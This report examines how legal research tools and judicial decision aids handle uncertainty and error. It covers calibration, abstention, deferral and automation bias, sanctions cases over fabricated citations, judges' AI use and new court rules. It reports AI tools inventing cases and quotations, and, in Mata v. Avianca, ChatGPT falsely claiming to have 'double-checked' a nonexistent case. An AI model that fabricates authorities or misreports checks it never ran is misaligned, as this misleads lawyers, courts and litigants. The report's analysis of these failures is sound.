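# How AI tools for judges and lawyers should express uncertainty and defer

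## Legal AI tools, and what calibration, abstention and deferral mean

Lawyers and judges use two kinds of software called legal AI. A legal research tool answers legal questions or drafts legal text, usually citing cases and statutes. It uses a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of writing how to continue a text. Examples include general chatbots such as ChatGPT and products built into subscription legal databases, such as Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Lexis+ AI. A decision aid gives a judge a score, a recommendation or a draft for a decision that the judge must make. The best-known example is the pretrial risk score, which software calculates from a few facts about an arrested person, such as age, pending charges and missed court dates. The score estimates the risk that the person, if released, will miss court or be arrested again before trial.

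Both kinds of tool make mistakes, and a wrong output usually looks just like a correct one. A research tool can misstate the law in the same confident prose it uses to state it correctly, and a risk score of 5 computed from the wrong person's criminal record looks like any other 5. Judges seem warier of the scores. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026), a study of how generative AI might change legal disputes, cites interviews in which German judges welcomed automating routine work such as issuing orders but were more critical of software that calculates risk scores for individuals and cases.

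### What a citation has to get right

An authority is a case, statute or rule that a writer cites to support a legal statement. Some authorities bind a court and others can only persuade it. Georgetown Law's *When and How to Use Secondary Sources and Persuasive Authority* (2018) gives the example of a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which binds the trial court for the Northern District of North Carolina because that court is inside the circuit. A Ninth Circuit ruling on the same point does not bind it. The binding part of a ruling is its holding, which is what the court decided on a point of law, and not the court's other remarks.

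The citation *Kontrick v. Ryan*, 540 U.S. 443, 447–48 (2004) refers to a case that begins on page 443 of volume 540 of the US Supreme Court's reports. The second set of page numbers is the pincite, short for pinpoint citation, which gives the page of the passage or idea the writer relies on, according to the CWSL Law Library at California Western School of Law. The Court held that certain filing deadlines in bankruptcy are not "jurisdictional", so a missed deadline does not by itself take away a court's power to hear the matter.

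A citation can fail in several ways. If the case does not exist, lawyers call the citation fabricated, and this is the error in most of the well-known sanction cases. If the case exists but does not say what the writer cites it for, it is a misrepresented authority, which a reader can discover only by reading the case. Even an accurate citation may be to a court whose rulings do not bind the judge.

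### How a language model comes to cite a case

A language model writes its answer one fragment of text at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment, based on the question and what it has written so far, and adds a likely one. Where a legal memo would normally cite a case, the likely continuation looks like a citation, with two party names, a volume, a reporter, a page and a year. The model doesn't look the case up at any point in this procedure. If the case is famous, the correct citation appeared so often in the training text that it is also the most likely continuation. But the model may produce a citation for an obscure case in which each part is plausible and the whole refers to no real case.

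*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led test of commercial legal research tools, calls this the "closed-book" setting. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for documents that match the question and adds their text to the model's input, along with the question, before the model writes an answer. If a user asks for the year of a little-known decision, such a system can copy the year from the database record instead of producing one that merely sounds right.

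This makes outright fabrication rarer, but the search can still return the wrong documents, and the model can misuse the right ones. Most search software ranks documents by how similar their text is to the question, whereas legal relevance also depends on the court, the date and whether a later case has overruled the one found. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned a real case with a working citation. Another judge had written the opinion, which was unpublished and hardly notable. The same product also gave an abortion-law standard that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022, and linked it to a real case that described the old standard and had not itself been overruled. These errors are arguably worse than invented cases, because the link works and the case is real.

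Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. By that measure, the three commercial tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of just over 200 questions. Those rates are out of date because the products tested were from 2024. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight retrieval systems, which combined two search methods with four language models, on 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation and a national civil code in French. The share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim ranged from 8% for the best pairing to 48% for the worst.

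The search method alone could make a large difference. On the data protection questions, GPT-5 produced such answers 20% of the time with a keyword search and 36% of the time with a search by meaning. These figures are best treated as rough estimates. Das and colleagues also give a stricter count, limited to claims that the evidence contradicts. On the civil code, the stricter count is higher than the broad one for several systems, which should be impossible if the broad count includes everything in the stricter one. GPT-5, the newest model they tested, is also no longer current.

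Their finding that many systems accept a false premise in a question is likely to stay relevant after the percentages are out of date. One question, for example, asked how the data protection regulation requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it does not require. On false-premise questions written by an independent legal expert, the GPT-5 systems still made an unsupported claim in 23% to 39% of their answers. More searching may not fix this. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that search repeatedly and reason between searches, describes how a false claim from an early round can become the input to the next, so that the error becomes more entrenched with each round.

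### Calibration

If errors will remain, the next best thing is a reliable sign of where they are likely to be. Calibration is how closely a tool's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. If a tool gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and about 80 are right, it is well calibrated at that level; if only 60 are right, it is overconfident. Researchers summarize such gaps in a single number, the calibration error. Nobody can judge calibration from one answer, because an answer given at 80% confidence may be among the 20 that are wrong.

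A calibrated tool can still be inaccurate or unhelpful. A research tool that is right 60% of the time and attaches "60%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a lawyer find the 40% of answers that are wrong. To be useful, its stated confidence has to differ between questions as well as match its accuracy on average.

In law, it can also be hard to say what "right" means. There is a clear answer to whether a case exists or whether a quotation appears on the cited page. But there may be no clear answer to whether a court will extend a doctrine to new facts, and Magesh and colleagues point out that no set of documents may settle a novel question. Pretrial scores raise a related problem, because one can check the predictions only for people whom a judge released. People in jail had little chance to miss a court date.

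Research on how people use machines gives "calibration" another meaning. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's court rules on AI by an author who works at one of the state's appeals courts, uses the word for the match between a lawyer's confidence in a tool and what the tool can do. A lawyer's confidence can be poorly calibrated even when the model attaches excellent probabilities to its answers, because the lawyer may ignore them and trust every answer. Williams calls the desired behaviour "appropriate reliance", which means accepting output when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not.

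### Abstention, deferral and the general disclaimer

A tool abstains when it declines to answer because the evidence or the model's confidence is insufficient. Suppose a law clerk asks whether a state's courts enforce a particular kind of lease clause, and the search returns only cases from other states. An abstaining tool would report that it found no decision from that state on the point, without drawing a conclusion. It might still list the out-of-state cases, as long as it does not present them as the answer.

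Deferral passes a question to a particular person who is better placed, or has the authority, to decide it. Suppose a judge's drafting tool is preparing a bail order and reaches the question of whether to release the defendant. The tool can lay out the statutory factors and the facts in the file that bear on each, and leave the ruling blank for the judge. Williams cites guidance from an advisory committee of the New York courts under which a judge may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment. Under such a rule, the tool should leave the bail decision to the judge even if its prediction were excellent. The lease question is different because a better database could remove the reason for abstaining.

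The notice under the chat window that answers may contain errors and important information should be checked is a general disclaimer, and is neither of these. Because it appears under every answer, right or wrong, it doesn't help users identify which answers to check. Lawyers may need the reminder, but a tool that invents a case has still answered the question, even if the disclaimer appears below it.

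Definitions of abstention vary somewhat between papers. *Twin Worlds* (2026), a paper on when models should decline to answer from given evidence, describes abstention as a model explicitly refraining from answering. The labelling instructions in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) apply the same idea to legal text, counting any response that reaches a legal conclusion as an attempt to answer, however many caveats surround it. That seems right, since a reader can still act on a hedged conclusion. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of AI agents that carry out tasks, uses a much broader definition that includes asking for clarification or flagging an unresolved issue for the user to decide. This may be adequate for software agents, but in a court it matters whether the question has reached a person with the power to decide it, and the broader definition would obscure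 that.

### Automation bias

A well-placed warning helps only if somebody acts on it. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. A judge shows automation bias if she sees in the file that an old conviction belongs to another man of the same name, but still detains the defendant because of a "high risk" score. If she had no way to discover the mix-up, relying on the score would not be automation bias, though the result for the defendant would be the same. Experiments have tried to measure how strong this bias is in judges and lawyers.

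Williams separates errors of commission, such as a misquoted source, from errors of omission, such as a controlling case that the tool never found. A careful reader can check for the first kind against the record, but can find the second only by doing the research again, because nothing in the text points to what is missing.

### How many judges use these tools

The best figures on judges' use of AI come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey of US federal judges led from Northwestern University. The researchers listed 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges and randomly selected about 29% of each group, 502 in total. They emailed these judges a short questionnaire in December 2025 and sent several reminders. When the survey closed after two and a half weeks, 112 judges had replied.

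Of those 112, just over 60% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most common tool was Westlaw's AI research product, at 38.4%, followed by ChatGPT at 28.6%. Legal research was the main purpose, at 30%. Only 4.5% used AI to "inform decisions" and 1.8% to "make decisions". All twelve tools were chatbots or legal research products, so the survey does not measure how many judges see pretrial risk scores.

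When Jaitley and colleagues asked judges what they used AI for, 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work", although only 38.4% had answered "never" for every listed tool. Fifteen judges ticked that box after reporting that they used at least one of the tools, seven rarely, five monthly and three weekly. Some may have forgotten an occasional search, or not thought of a feature inside Westlaw as AI. Judges also know only part of what happens in their chambers. One judge, in a comment highlighted by the legal technology site LawNext, recalled a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, had an AI write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases in the AI's memo were fake.

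In Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, Linna calls the random sample a good foundation for extrapolating to all federal judges, subject to the usual limits of surveys. That is partly fair, because random selection kept the researchers from choosing whom to ask. But it didn't control who answered, and only 22% did, with 390 of the 502 judges not responding. The stated margin of error, about 9 percentage points either way, covers only chance variation in who was sampled. It would not account for bias if judges enthusiastic about AI were more likely to reply than sceptical ones.

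If the judges who did not reply used AI at half the rate of those who did, about 38% of the sample would be users, not 62%. The share would be 14% if none of them used it and 91% if all did, though neither extreme is believable. The bias could run in either direction, since some users may have preferred not to say so. Results for individual courts are even weaker, since only six appeals judges replied. The survey establishes that dozens of federal judges were already using these tools at the end of 2025, mostly now and then and mostly for research, but it cannot show the share among all federal judges to within a few points.

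Lawyers' use of generative AI is growing quickly. Williams cites industry surveys in which the share of legal professionals using it rose from 14% to 26% in a year, and organisation-wide use then reached roughly 40% in 2026.

Developers could simply have these tools decline to answer whenever there is doubt, but that would make them less useful. Ask Practical Law AI, one of the products that Magesh and colleagues tested, either refused to answer or answered without supporting citations on more than 60% of their questions, and a lawyer with a filing due tomorrow will soon stop using such a tool. But when a tool answers everything with the same confidence, invented cases reach judges. Developers therefore have to decide what a tool should output when it is unsure, such as when a clerk asks whether a late filing is fatal to a claim and the search returns two conflicting cases.

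## AI errors found in court filings and judges' orders

When a judge suspects that a citation is fake, the judge usually orders the lawyer to explain it. The lawyer's reply often describes what they typed into the AI tool, what it returned and what they checked. These replies can be self-serving, since the lawyer is trying to avoid a penalty, but few other records show in such detail how a professional failed to catch a wrong answer.

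### Mata v. Avianca

In the first well-known case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the suit because it was filed after the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused that limit. His firm's research subscription covered few federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he assumed was a kind of super search engine.

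Castel (2023), the judge's sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, quotes the prompts Schwartz gave ChatGPT. He first told it to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. ChatGPT replied that the answer depended on the law of the country where the suit was filed, then stated that a bankruptcy filing does pause the limit. The caveat was misleading, though it looks like proper legal caution, because courts have generally read the treaty as setting a uniform limit. Schwartz then asked for "case law in support", for specific holdings and for more cases, and Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up."

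One of the invented cases was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339, a citation that leads to a real opinion from another court in an unrelated case, *J.D. v. Azar*. Schwartz tried to look up *Varghese*, could not find it, and did not tell the court. He testified that he thought the case might be unpublished or hard to access, because it never occurred to him that ChatGPT could make one up. On his account, this was a clear case of automation bias. Castel did not accept all of that account and found that Schwartz had consciously avoided confirming what he had good reason to suspect.

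Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cited cases, and the court ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. Mata's lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. The *Varghese* excerpt began with a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, switched to Anish Varghese, whom the airline had refused to let board, and ended without a conclusion. Another invented opinion cited itself as precedent. Peter LoDuca, the colleague who signed the original filing, had checked its style and grammar but had not read any of the cases it cited.

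Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quotes the reply in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*. ChatGPT apologised for earlier confusion and said that "upon double-checking" the case did exist and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. ChatGPT had no way to double-check anything, as Willison points out, but claiming to have checked is a common way to answer "are you sure?"

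In his first affidavit, Schwartz implied that this reply had misled him. In his second, he said that he had already suspected the case was fake and that the reply confirmed his suspicion about ChatGPT. Castel counted the changing story as evidence of bad faith. On either account, the reply could not have helped anyone decide whether the case existed.

Willison found a better warning sign when he asked ChatGPT to summarise *Varghese*. The same prompt sometimes produced a realistic fake summary and sometimes an apology that it could find no information. Many chatbots can now search the web, so a chatbot's claim to have checked a case may be true, but the user still cannot tell from the claim alone. A useful reply would have shown the result of the check, which was that the citation given for *Varghese*, 925 F.3d 1339, leads to *J.D. v. Azar*. The general disclaimer about inaccurate information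 on the ChatGPT page made no difference.

Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to Mata and to every judge falsely named as an author of the fake opinions. During the sanctions proceedings, the lawyers defending Schwartz and the firm had accidentally listed three of the invented cases as authorities in their own brief, though they caught the mistake themselves. Fake authorities are now common enough that legal databases have had to decide how to represent them, which UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses.

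The original filing in *Mata* cited some real authorities as well as invented cases. According to a footnote in Judge Castel's order, only one of the real authorities fully supported the point for which the filing cited it, and one more did so in part.

### Real cases with invented quotations

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal decided in September 2025, the court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated, although most of the cases were real. The lawyer said he had written the drafts himself, used ChatGPT to improve the prose, and then run the result through other AI tools to look for errors. He did not read the final text before filing. The court fined him $10,000.

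If that account is right, the lawyer never asked the tool a legal question, so it had no question to decline. An editing tool could have exposed the problem by listing every quotation it added or changed, or limited it by leaving quoted text alone. The second round of AI checking doesn't seem to have helped. Asking another model whether a brief contains errors doesn't replace reading the cases, and it may have given him false confidence.

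The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) involved a product made for lawyers. John Farris had pleaded guilty to federal charges and was appealing a longer sentencing range he had received for playing a leading role in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload case documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, to produce a first draft, which Howe then worked on for six hours. The appeals judges first grew suspicious because the file he submitted was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

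Every authority the judges questioned was real, but three quotations did not appear in the sources cited, and the judges could find nothing similar elsewhere. The brief also said that the court had reversed a role increase in the earlier case *Washington*, when it had upheld one. It quoted the court in another case, *Anthony*, as finding no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone. That defendant had actually conceded that he was a director and supervisor, and he won on a narrow point about counting that was irrelevant to Farris.

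Howe admitted that he had not properly reviewed the draft. Looking up the citations would have shown only that the cases existed. A text search for each quotation would have found no match, and a line giving the outcome of *Washington* would have shown that the court ruled the other way. If CoCounsel had left the quotations blank and reported that it had found no case reversing the increase on similar facts, Howe would have had a weaker but accurate draft.

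The Sixth Circuit removed Howe from the appeal, refused to pay him for it, and sent its opinion to the authorities that handle lawyer discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs.

Government lawyers have made the same mistake. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a court publicly reprimanded a former federal prosecutor who had drafted a brief with generative AI and not checked it. The brief contained fabricated quotations and misstated what courts had held.

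*Mercante v. Tarzia*, an October 2026 order from the federal court for the Eastern District of New York, involved another Westlaw product. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), a study of what models do when the right legal authority is missing, reports that the person who wrote the filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. If the tool printed the passage it relied on beside each proposition, the user could at least compare the two.

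Courts normally rely on the opposing side to catch bad citations, as Avianca's lawyers did, but this does not always happen. In *Noland*, the court refused to award the opposing side its legal fees, partly because its lawyers had not reported the fabricated quotations. In June 2026, Judge Sharion Aycock of the federal court in northern Mississippi issued an order in a case where lawyers on both sides had cited nonexistent cases. When neither side checks the citations, the judge and the judge's staff must do it.

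### Errors in judges' own orders

In 2025, two federal judges withdrew orders that contained AI errors made in their own chambers. Both wrote to Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, to explain what had happened.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued a decision in a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Lawyers pointed out that it misstated the outcomes of real cases and included quotations that did not appear in them. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and without telling anyone, and that the decision had gone out before the usual review. Chambers policy already banned generative AI for research and drafting, but Neals had told staff about it only in person. He later put the ban in writing for all clerks and interns.

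Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued an order temporarily blocking a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and cited a case that does not exist. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public information on the docket, and that an early draft had been published without the normal checks. A second clerk must now review every draft independently, and staff must attach printed copies of the cases it cites.

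Wingate's change is probably more useful for catching errors because it works even if nobody admits to having used AI. A ban depends on staff obeying it, and the intern in Neals's chambers had already broken one. Printed cases also make false quotations easier to spot, although somebody still has to read them.

Neither judge had seen the tool's output. An intern or clerk had turned it into a draft, and any on-screen warning would have been lost when they copied the text. LoDuca had not seen the output either, because he signed what Schwartz had written. A tool therefore needs to mark any doubtful citation in the draft itself, next to the citation, where the person who signs will see the warning.

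False citations have since affected the outcomes of cases. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order in *Payne v. State* and suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris who keeps a public database of such decisions, lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI. Later that month, a California appeals court reversed a judgment in *H.C. v. Contreras*, which Charlotin lists under both a lawyer and a judge. These entries suggest that an error in one side's papers can pass into a ruling. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist.

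### What Charlotin's database records

Charlotin's database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and Charlotin calls including them a judgment call. According to Demir, the database had 2,203 entries on 19 October 2026, 1,264 of them from 2026.

Each entry labels the errors and says whether they concern case law, legislation or something else, such as an exhibit. There are four main labels, and they call for different checks:

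| Label | Error | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | The source does not exist | Looking up the citation |
| False quotes | The quoted words are not in the source | Searching the source for those words |
| Misrepresented | The source does not support the statement | Reading the relevant part of the source |
| Outdated advice | The law has changed, for example because a higher court overturned the case | Checking what later courts and legislatures did |

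Of the 2,203 matters, Demir counts 933, or 42%, in which somebody cited a real authority for something it does not support. A program that only checks whether citations exist would approve all of these citations. It would also approve false quotations from real cases, which are labelled separately. In *Miller v. Regions Bank*, for example, Charlotin records four false quotations and no fabricated source. The court removed the lawyer from the case, banned them from practising before it for six months, and referred them to the bar.

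One filing can contain several kinds of error, so it doesn't follow that 42% of these filings would have passed an existence check. Among the 50 newest entries at the end of May 2026, 28 record a misrepresented authority, and 26 of those also record something fabricated. An existence check would often have flagged the filing but missed some of its errors, and a lawyer who then deleted only the fake case would still have misled the court.

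The overlap may also reflect how judges find these errors. A citation to a nonexistent case is easy to notice, and it gives the judge a reason to read the other cited cases closely. The judge has no such reason when a brief cites only real cases but misstates one of them. Misrepresented authorities are therefore probably undercounted by more than fabricated ones, though the database cannot show by how much.

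The database's total cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. It also leaves out errors that nobody noticed, or that a judge noticed but did not think worth mentioning. If the number of entries doubles, there may be twice as many bad filings, or judges may be checking twice as often.

Some of the database's growth comes from finding older decisions. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 on 29 December 2025. By October 2026, the database had 939 entries from before 2026, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 of them after that count. One case can also have several entries, and there may be a few duplicates. In January 2026, Charlotin listed two Maryland decisions from the same day with nearly identical party names.

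The database is also weak evidence about which tools cause the errors. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 US entries involving lawyers in a copy it downloaded on 12 October. Only 117 of them name a tool. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. A policy against ChatGPT alone would therefore miss many of the known cases. ChatGPT's higher count doesn't show that it is the riskier choice, since it may have more users.

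Most of the US entries also involve people representing themselves rather than lawyers (885 of 1,492, by Vaquill's count). They may have no subscription to a legal database and no colleague to ask, so advice to "verify with a lawyer" is of little use. A tool that serves the public should link to a free copy of the opinion or say that it could not find one.

### Sanctions

Most entries do not involve a large fine, and many record only a warning. Vaquill found a dollar figure above $1 in 158 of the 587 US lawyer entries, with a median of $3,000. These amounts include both fines and orders to pay the other side's legal fees, which helps explain why they vary widely.

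The Fifth Circuit (2026) ordered a lawyer in *Fletcher v. Experian* to pay $2,500, which is near the lower end of the range. She had used AI to draft most or all of a reply brief, failed to check it, and was not forthcoming when the court asked about it. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, the lawyers had to pay the other side $31,100 over briefs with nine incorrect citations, according to the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *The Growing Misuse of Gen AI in Federal Court*. The largest amount Vaquill found in a US case involving a lawyer was $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The lawyers there had deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases were cited for, and the court called this a cover-up.

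The penalty depends on the number of errors and on how the lawyer responds once someone points them out. The New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* lists prompt admission and correction among the factors that courts usually weigh. Judge Castel wrote that the record in *Mata* would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca questioned the cases. A tool that logged its searches and sources would help a lawyer give the court a full answer quickly.

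Courts have also adopted rules on checking AI output, but penalties and training have not stopped the errors. In *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, a December 2025 case from northern Mississippi, the court disqualified the lawyers, imposed a monetary sanction and ordered an audit of all their past filings. According to Charlotin's entry, the court had identified five other cases in which the same firm or lawyer admitted misusing AI, even though the lawyers had attended training.

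## What court rules ask of people who use AI

Court rules on AI generally do one or more of four things: direct people to check the output, make them disclose that they used AI, require a court to write a policy for its own judges and staff, or ban certain uses. Almost all of them bind a person, such as the lawyer who signs a filing or the judge who signs an order, rather than the software. The European Union's AI Act is the main exception, because it sets requirements for the system and the company that supplies it.

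### Checking before signing

American lawyers had to check the authorities they cited long before chatbots existed. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing in a civil case in federal trial court certifies that, as far as they know after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The rule doesn't mention AI, but Judge Castel used it to sanction the lawyers in *Mata*. Rule 11 also covers people who represent themselves, as the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) noted in a letter to Senator Grassley.

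"Reasonable inquiry" leaves open how much checking is enough when a tool is usually right. The American Bar Association, whose ethics opinions are influential but not binding, addressed this in Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. The opinion applies lawyers' existing duties, including competence, confidentiality, candour to the court and supervision of staff, to their use of AI. Under the opinion, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has found a tool's summaries accurate for a sample of contracts may not have to read every contract. A product built for legal work may also need less checking if the lawyer has good experience with it, but lawyers must still review citations and analysis before filing them.

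Sampling makes sense for a large set of contracts but is risky for citations. A sample shows roughly how often the tool errs, but a court can sanction the lawyer for a single bad citation outside the sample. The tool in *Farris* was also built for lawyers.

In 2026, several states spelled out the duty to check citations. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments* (2026), No. SC2026-0673, changed what a signature on a filing means. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) gave judges a model rule they can adopt. The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) and the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) propose similar changes.

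| Rule | Status | What the signer or lawyer must ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Florida rule 2.515(d)(2) | In force since 15 June 2026 | The authorities exist and are accurately cited |
| New York model rule, Part 161 | Available since 1 June 2026; each court may choose to adopt it | The paper contains no fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes or other material |
| Texas civil Rule 13 and appellate Rule 9 | Preliminary approval in June 2026 | The filing is accurate, and its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated |
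| California rule 3.3, new comment | Proposed; second comment period closed on 6 August 2026 | The authorities exist and are accurate, and none is fabricated, misstated or taken out of context |

The Texas court expected its amendments to take effect on 1 October, but the list of orders from the Supreme Court of Texas (2026) showed no final approval by 22 September. In October, Demir still described the Texas and California changes as proposals.

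These wordings cover different errors. The New York model rule targets fabricated material, so misdescribing a real case would fall under older duties on false statements and frivolous arguments. Florida's phrase "accurately cited" could mean that the volume and page are right, or that the case supports the point. California's proposed comment is the clearest because it expressly includes misstatements. The wording matters because many entries in Charlotin's database involve a misrepresented authority.

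The Texas draft covers fabricated holdings, but an official comment excludes disputes about how to interpret or apply a real case. In feedback on an earlier draft to the Texas Supreme Court Advisory Committee (2026), Rich Phillips warned that punishing "inaccurate" accounts of a holding would invite a sanctions motion whenever two sides disagreed about what a case means. The comment's distinction seems about right, because the record shows whether the court in *Washington* upheld or reversed the sentence increase, but lawyers can still argue about how far its reasoning extends to another defendant.

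The rules also differ in how they treat honest mistakes. In Florida, signers vouch only to the best of their knowledge that there are good grounds for a document, but the new promise about authorities has no such qualification. If that promise is read literally, a lawyer who checked carefully but missed one wrong citation has broken it, though the judge need not impose a sanction.

Texas case law allows sanctions under Rule 13 only for a groundless filing made in bad faith or to harass, so a lawyer who sincerely trusted a chatbot may escape sanctions. The advisory committee's drafting group proposed counting fictitious citations as bad faith. The court's own draft instead makes verification a separate promise, which a signer can break without bad faith. But it requires sanctions to be proportionate, and a judge who dismisses a case without trying a lesser penalty must explain why.

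California's amendment would have less direct force because it is a comment, which guides lawyers in reading the rule but cannot by itself support discipline. The package it belongs to, the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amended Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026), is broader in other ways. It would have lawyers verify authorities they cite to clients and other parties, not only to courts. Managing lawyers would have to make reasonable efforts to set AI policies, and lawyers would have to instruct non-lawyer staff on using AI. That instruction would matter in a case like *Farris*, where a staff member uploaded the documents to CoCounsel.

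Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that the state's judges now require lawyers and self-represented people to verify AI-generated evidence as well as legal authorities, and threaten sanctions that could end a case.

### Disclosing AI use

Several of Florida's local circuits had ordered people to disclose AI use and certify that their filings were accurate. When the state's Supreme Court changed its signature rule, Chief Justice Carlos Muñiz issued a companion order forbidding local courts to impose either requirement. Muñiz called the local orders reasonable but said they had created a patchwork of obligations.

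Under New York's policy, too, courts should not require disclosure, because the same duties apply to every filing whether or not AI helped write it. According to Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026), the court system's advisory committee thought a certification implicit in the signature would work better than a disclosure rule or a ban. The Fifth Circuit proposed a disclosure rule and then withdrew it. But a California bill, in the version ComplexDiscovery describes, would require lawyers to disclose generative AI use for every document they submit to a court and to verify the output.

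Disclosure does little to help a judge find an error. As AI becomes part of ordinary research and word-processing software, most filings would carry the same notice, making it no more informative than the general disclaimer under a chat window.

The Texas drafting group's memo is a small example. It includes a meeting summary, labelled as the work of Microsoft's Copilot, that dates the meeting to 20 January, but the heading above the summary says 30 January. The memo's opening page, which has no AI label, also says 20 January, so the discrepancy may not have come from Copilot.

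Disclosure is more useful after somebody has found an error, because the judge then knows to ask which tool the lawyer used and what they checked.

### Policies and guidance for judges

Courts rely on internal policies and guidance to govern judges' use of AI, because no opposing party can seek Rule 11 sanctions against a judge. California's Rule 10.430, in effect since 1 September 2025, requires the state's courts to either ban generative AI or adopt a policy on its use. Under the policy, users must take reasonable steps to verify AI output and correct anything erroneous or hallucinated.

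California's rule covers court staff who use AI for any purpose, but it covers judges only when they use AI for work outside their role in deciding cases. For that role, a separate document, Standard 10.80, gives judges similar advice that they are not required to follow. As a result, when a law clerk uses AI to draft an order, the rule applies to the clerk but not to the judge who signs it.

Federal judges have had interim guidance on AI since 31 July 2025. According to the Administrative Office's letter, the guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It recommends that users independently verify all output and consider whether to disclose their use, and to whom. The trade publication MeriTalk describes the guidance as voluntary. The judiciary's AI task force wrote it as a stopgap while working on permanent policy, and encouraged individual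 courts to define the tasks for which staff may use approved tools. Judges and their staff therefore have to check their own court's policy as well as the national guidance.

One recommendation calls for "extreme caution" when AI helps with novel legal questions. This is more specific than the usual instruction to check everything, and it gives a judge some idea of where to be most careful. It would fail, though, if a tool presented a novel question as settled.

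The guidance for judges in England and Wales, revised in October 2025, treats AI tools as a poor way to find new information that a judge cannot verify independently, but a possible way to be reminded of material the judge would recognise as correct. It advises against using them for legal research and suggests tasks such as summarising text. Judges remain personally responsible for material issued in their name, but they do not generally have to disclose the preparatory work behind a judgment.

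The English guidance also lists signs that a party's submission may come from AI, including unfamiliar cases, American spelling, and arguments that don't match the judge's general understanding of the law. These signs can help judges catch crude fabrications, but they would not have exposed the false quotations in *Farris*, which were attributed to familiar sources in the right jurisdiction.

The New York State Unified Court System also has an internal AI policy, announced in *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025), that covers all of its functions and devices. Complete bans on AI are harder to enforce, as the breach in Judge Neals's chambers showed.

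### Duties on the system in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. A tool that finds authorities for a judge or drafts the legal reasoning in a judgment is therefore likely to count as high-risk. A tool that only removes names from published judgments does not, because the Act treats this as an ancillary administrative task.

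A tool can be "high-risk" without often being wrong. The category doesn't cover tools that only lawyers use, so the same research product could be high-risk when a company sells it to courts but not when it sells it to law firms. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, but not if they profile people. A pretrial risk score would have trouble qualifying because it uses personal data to predict what someone will do.

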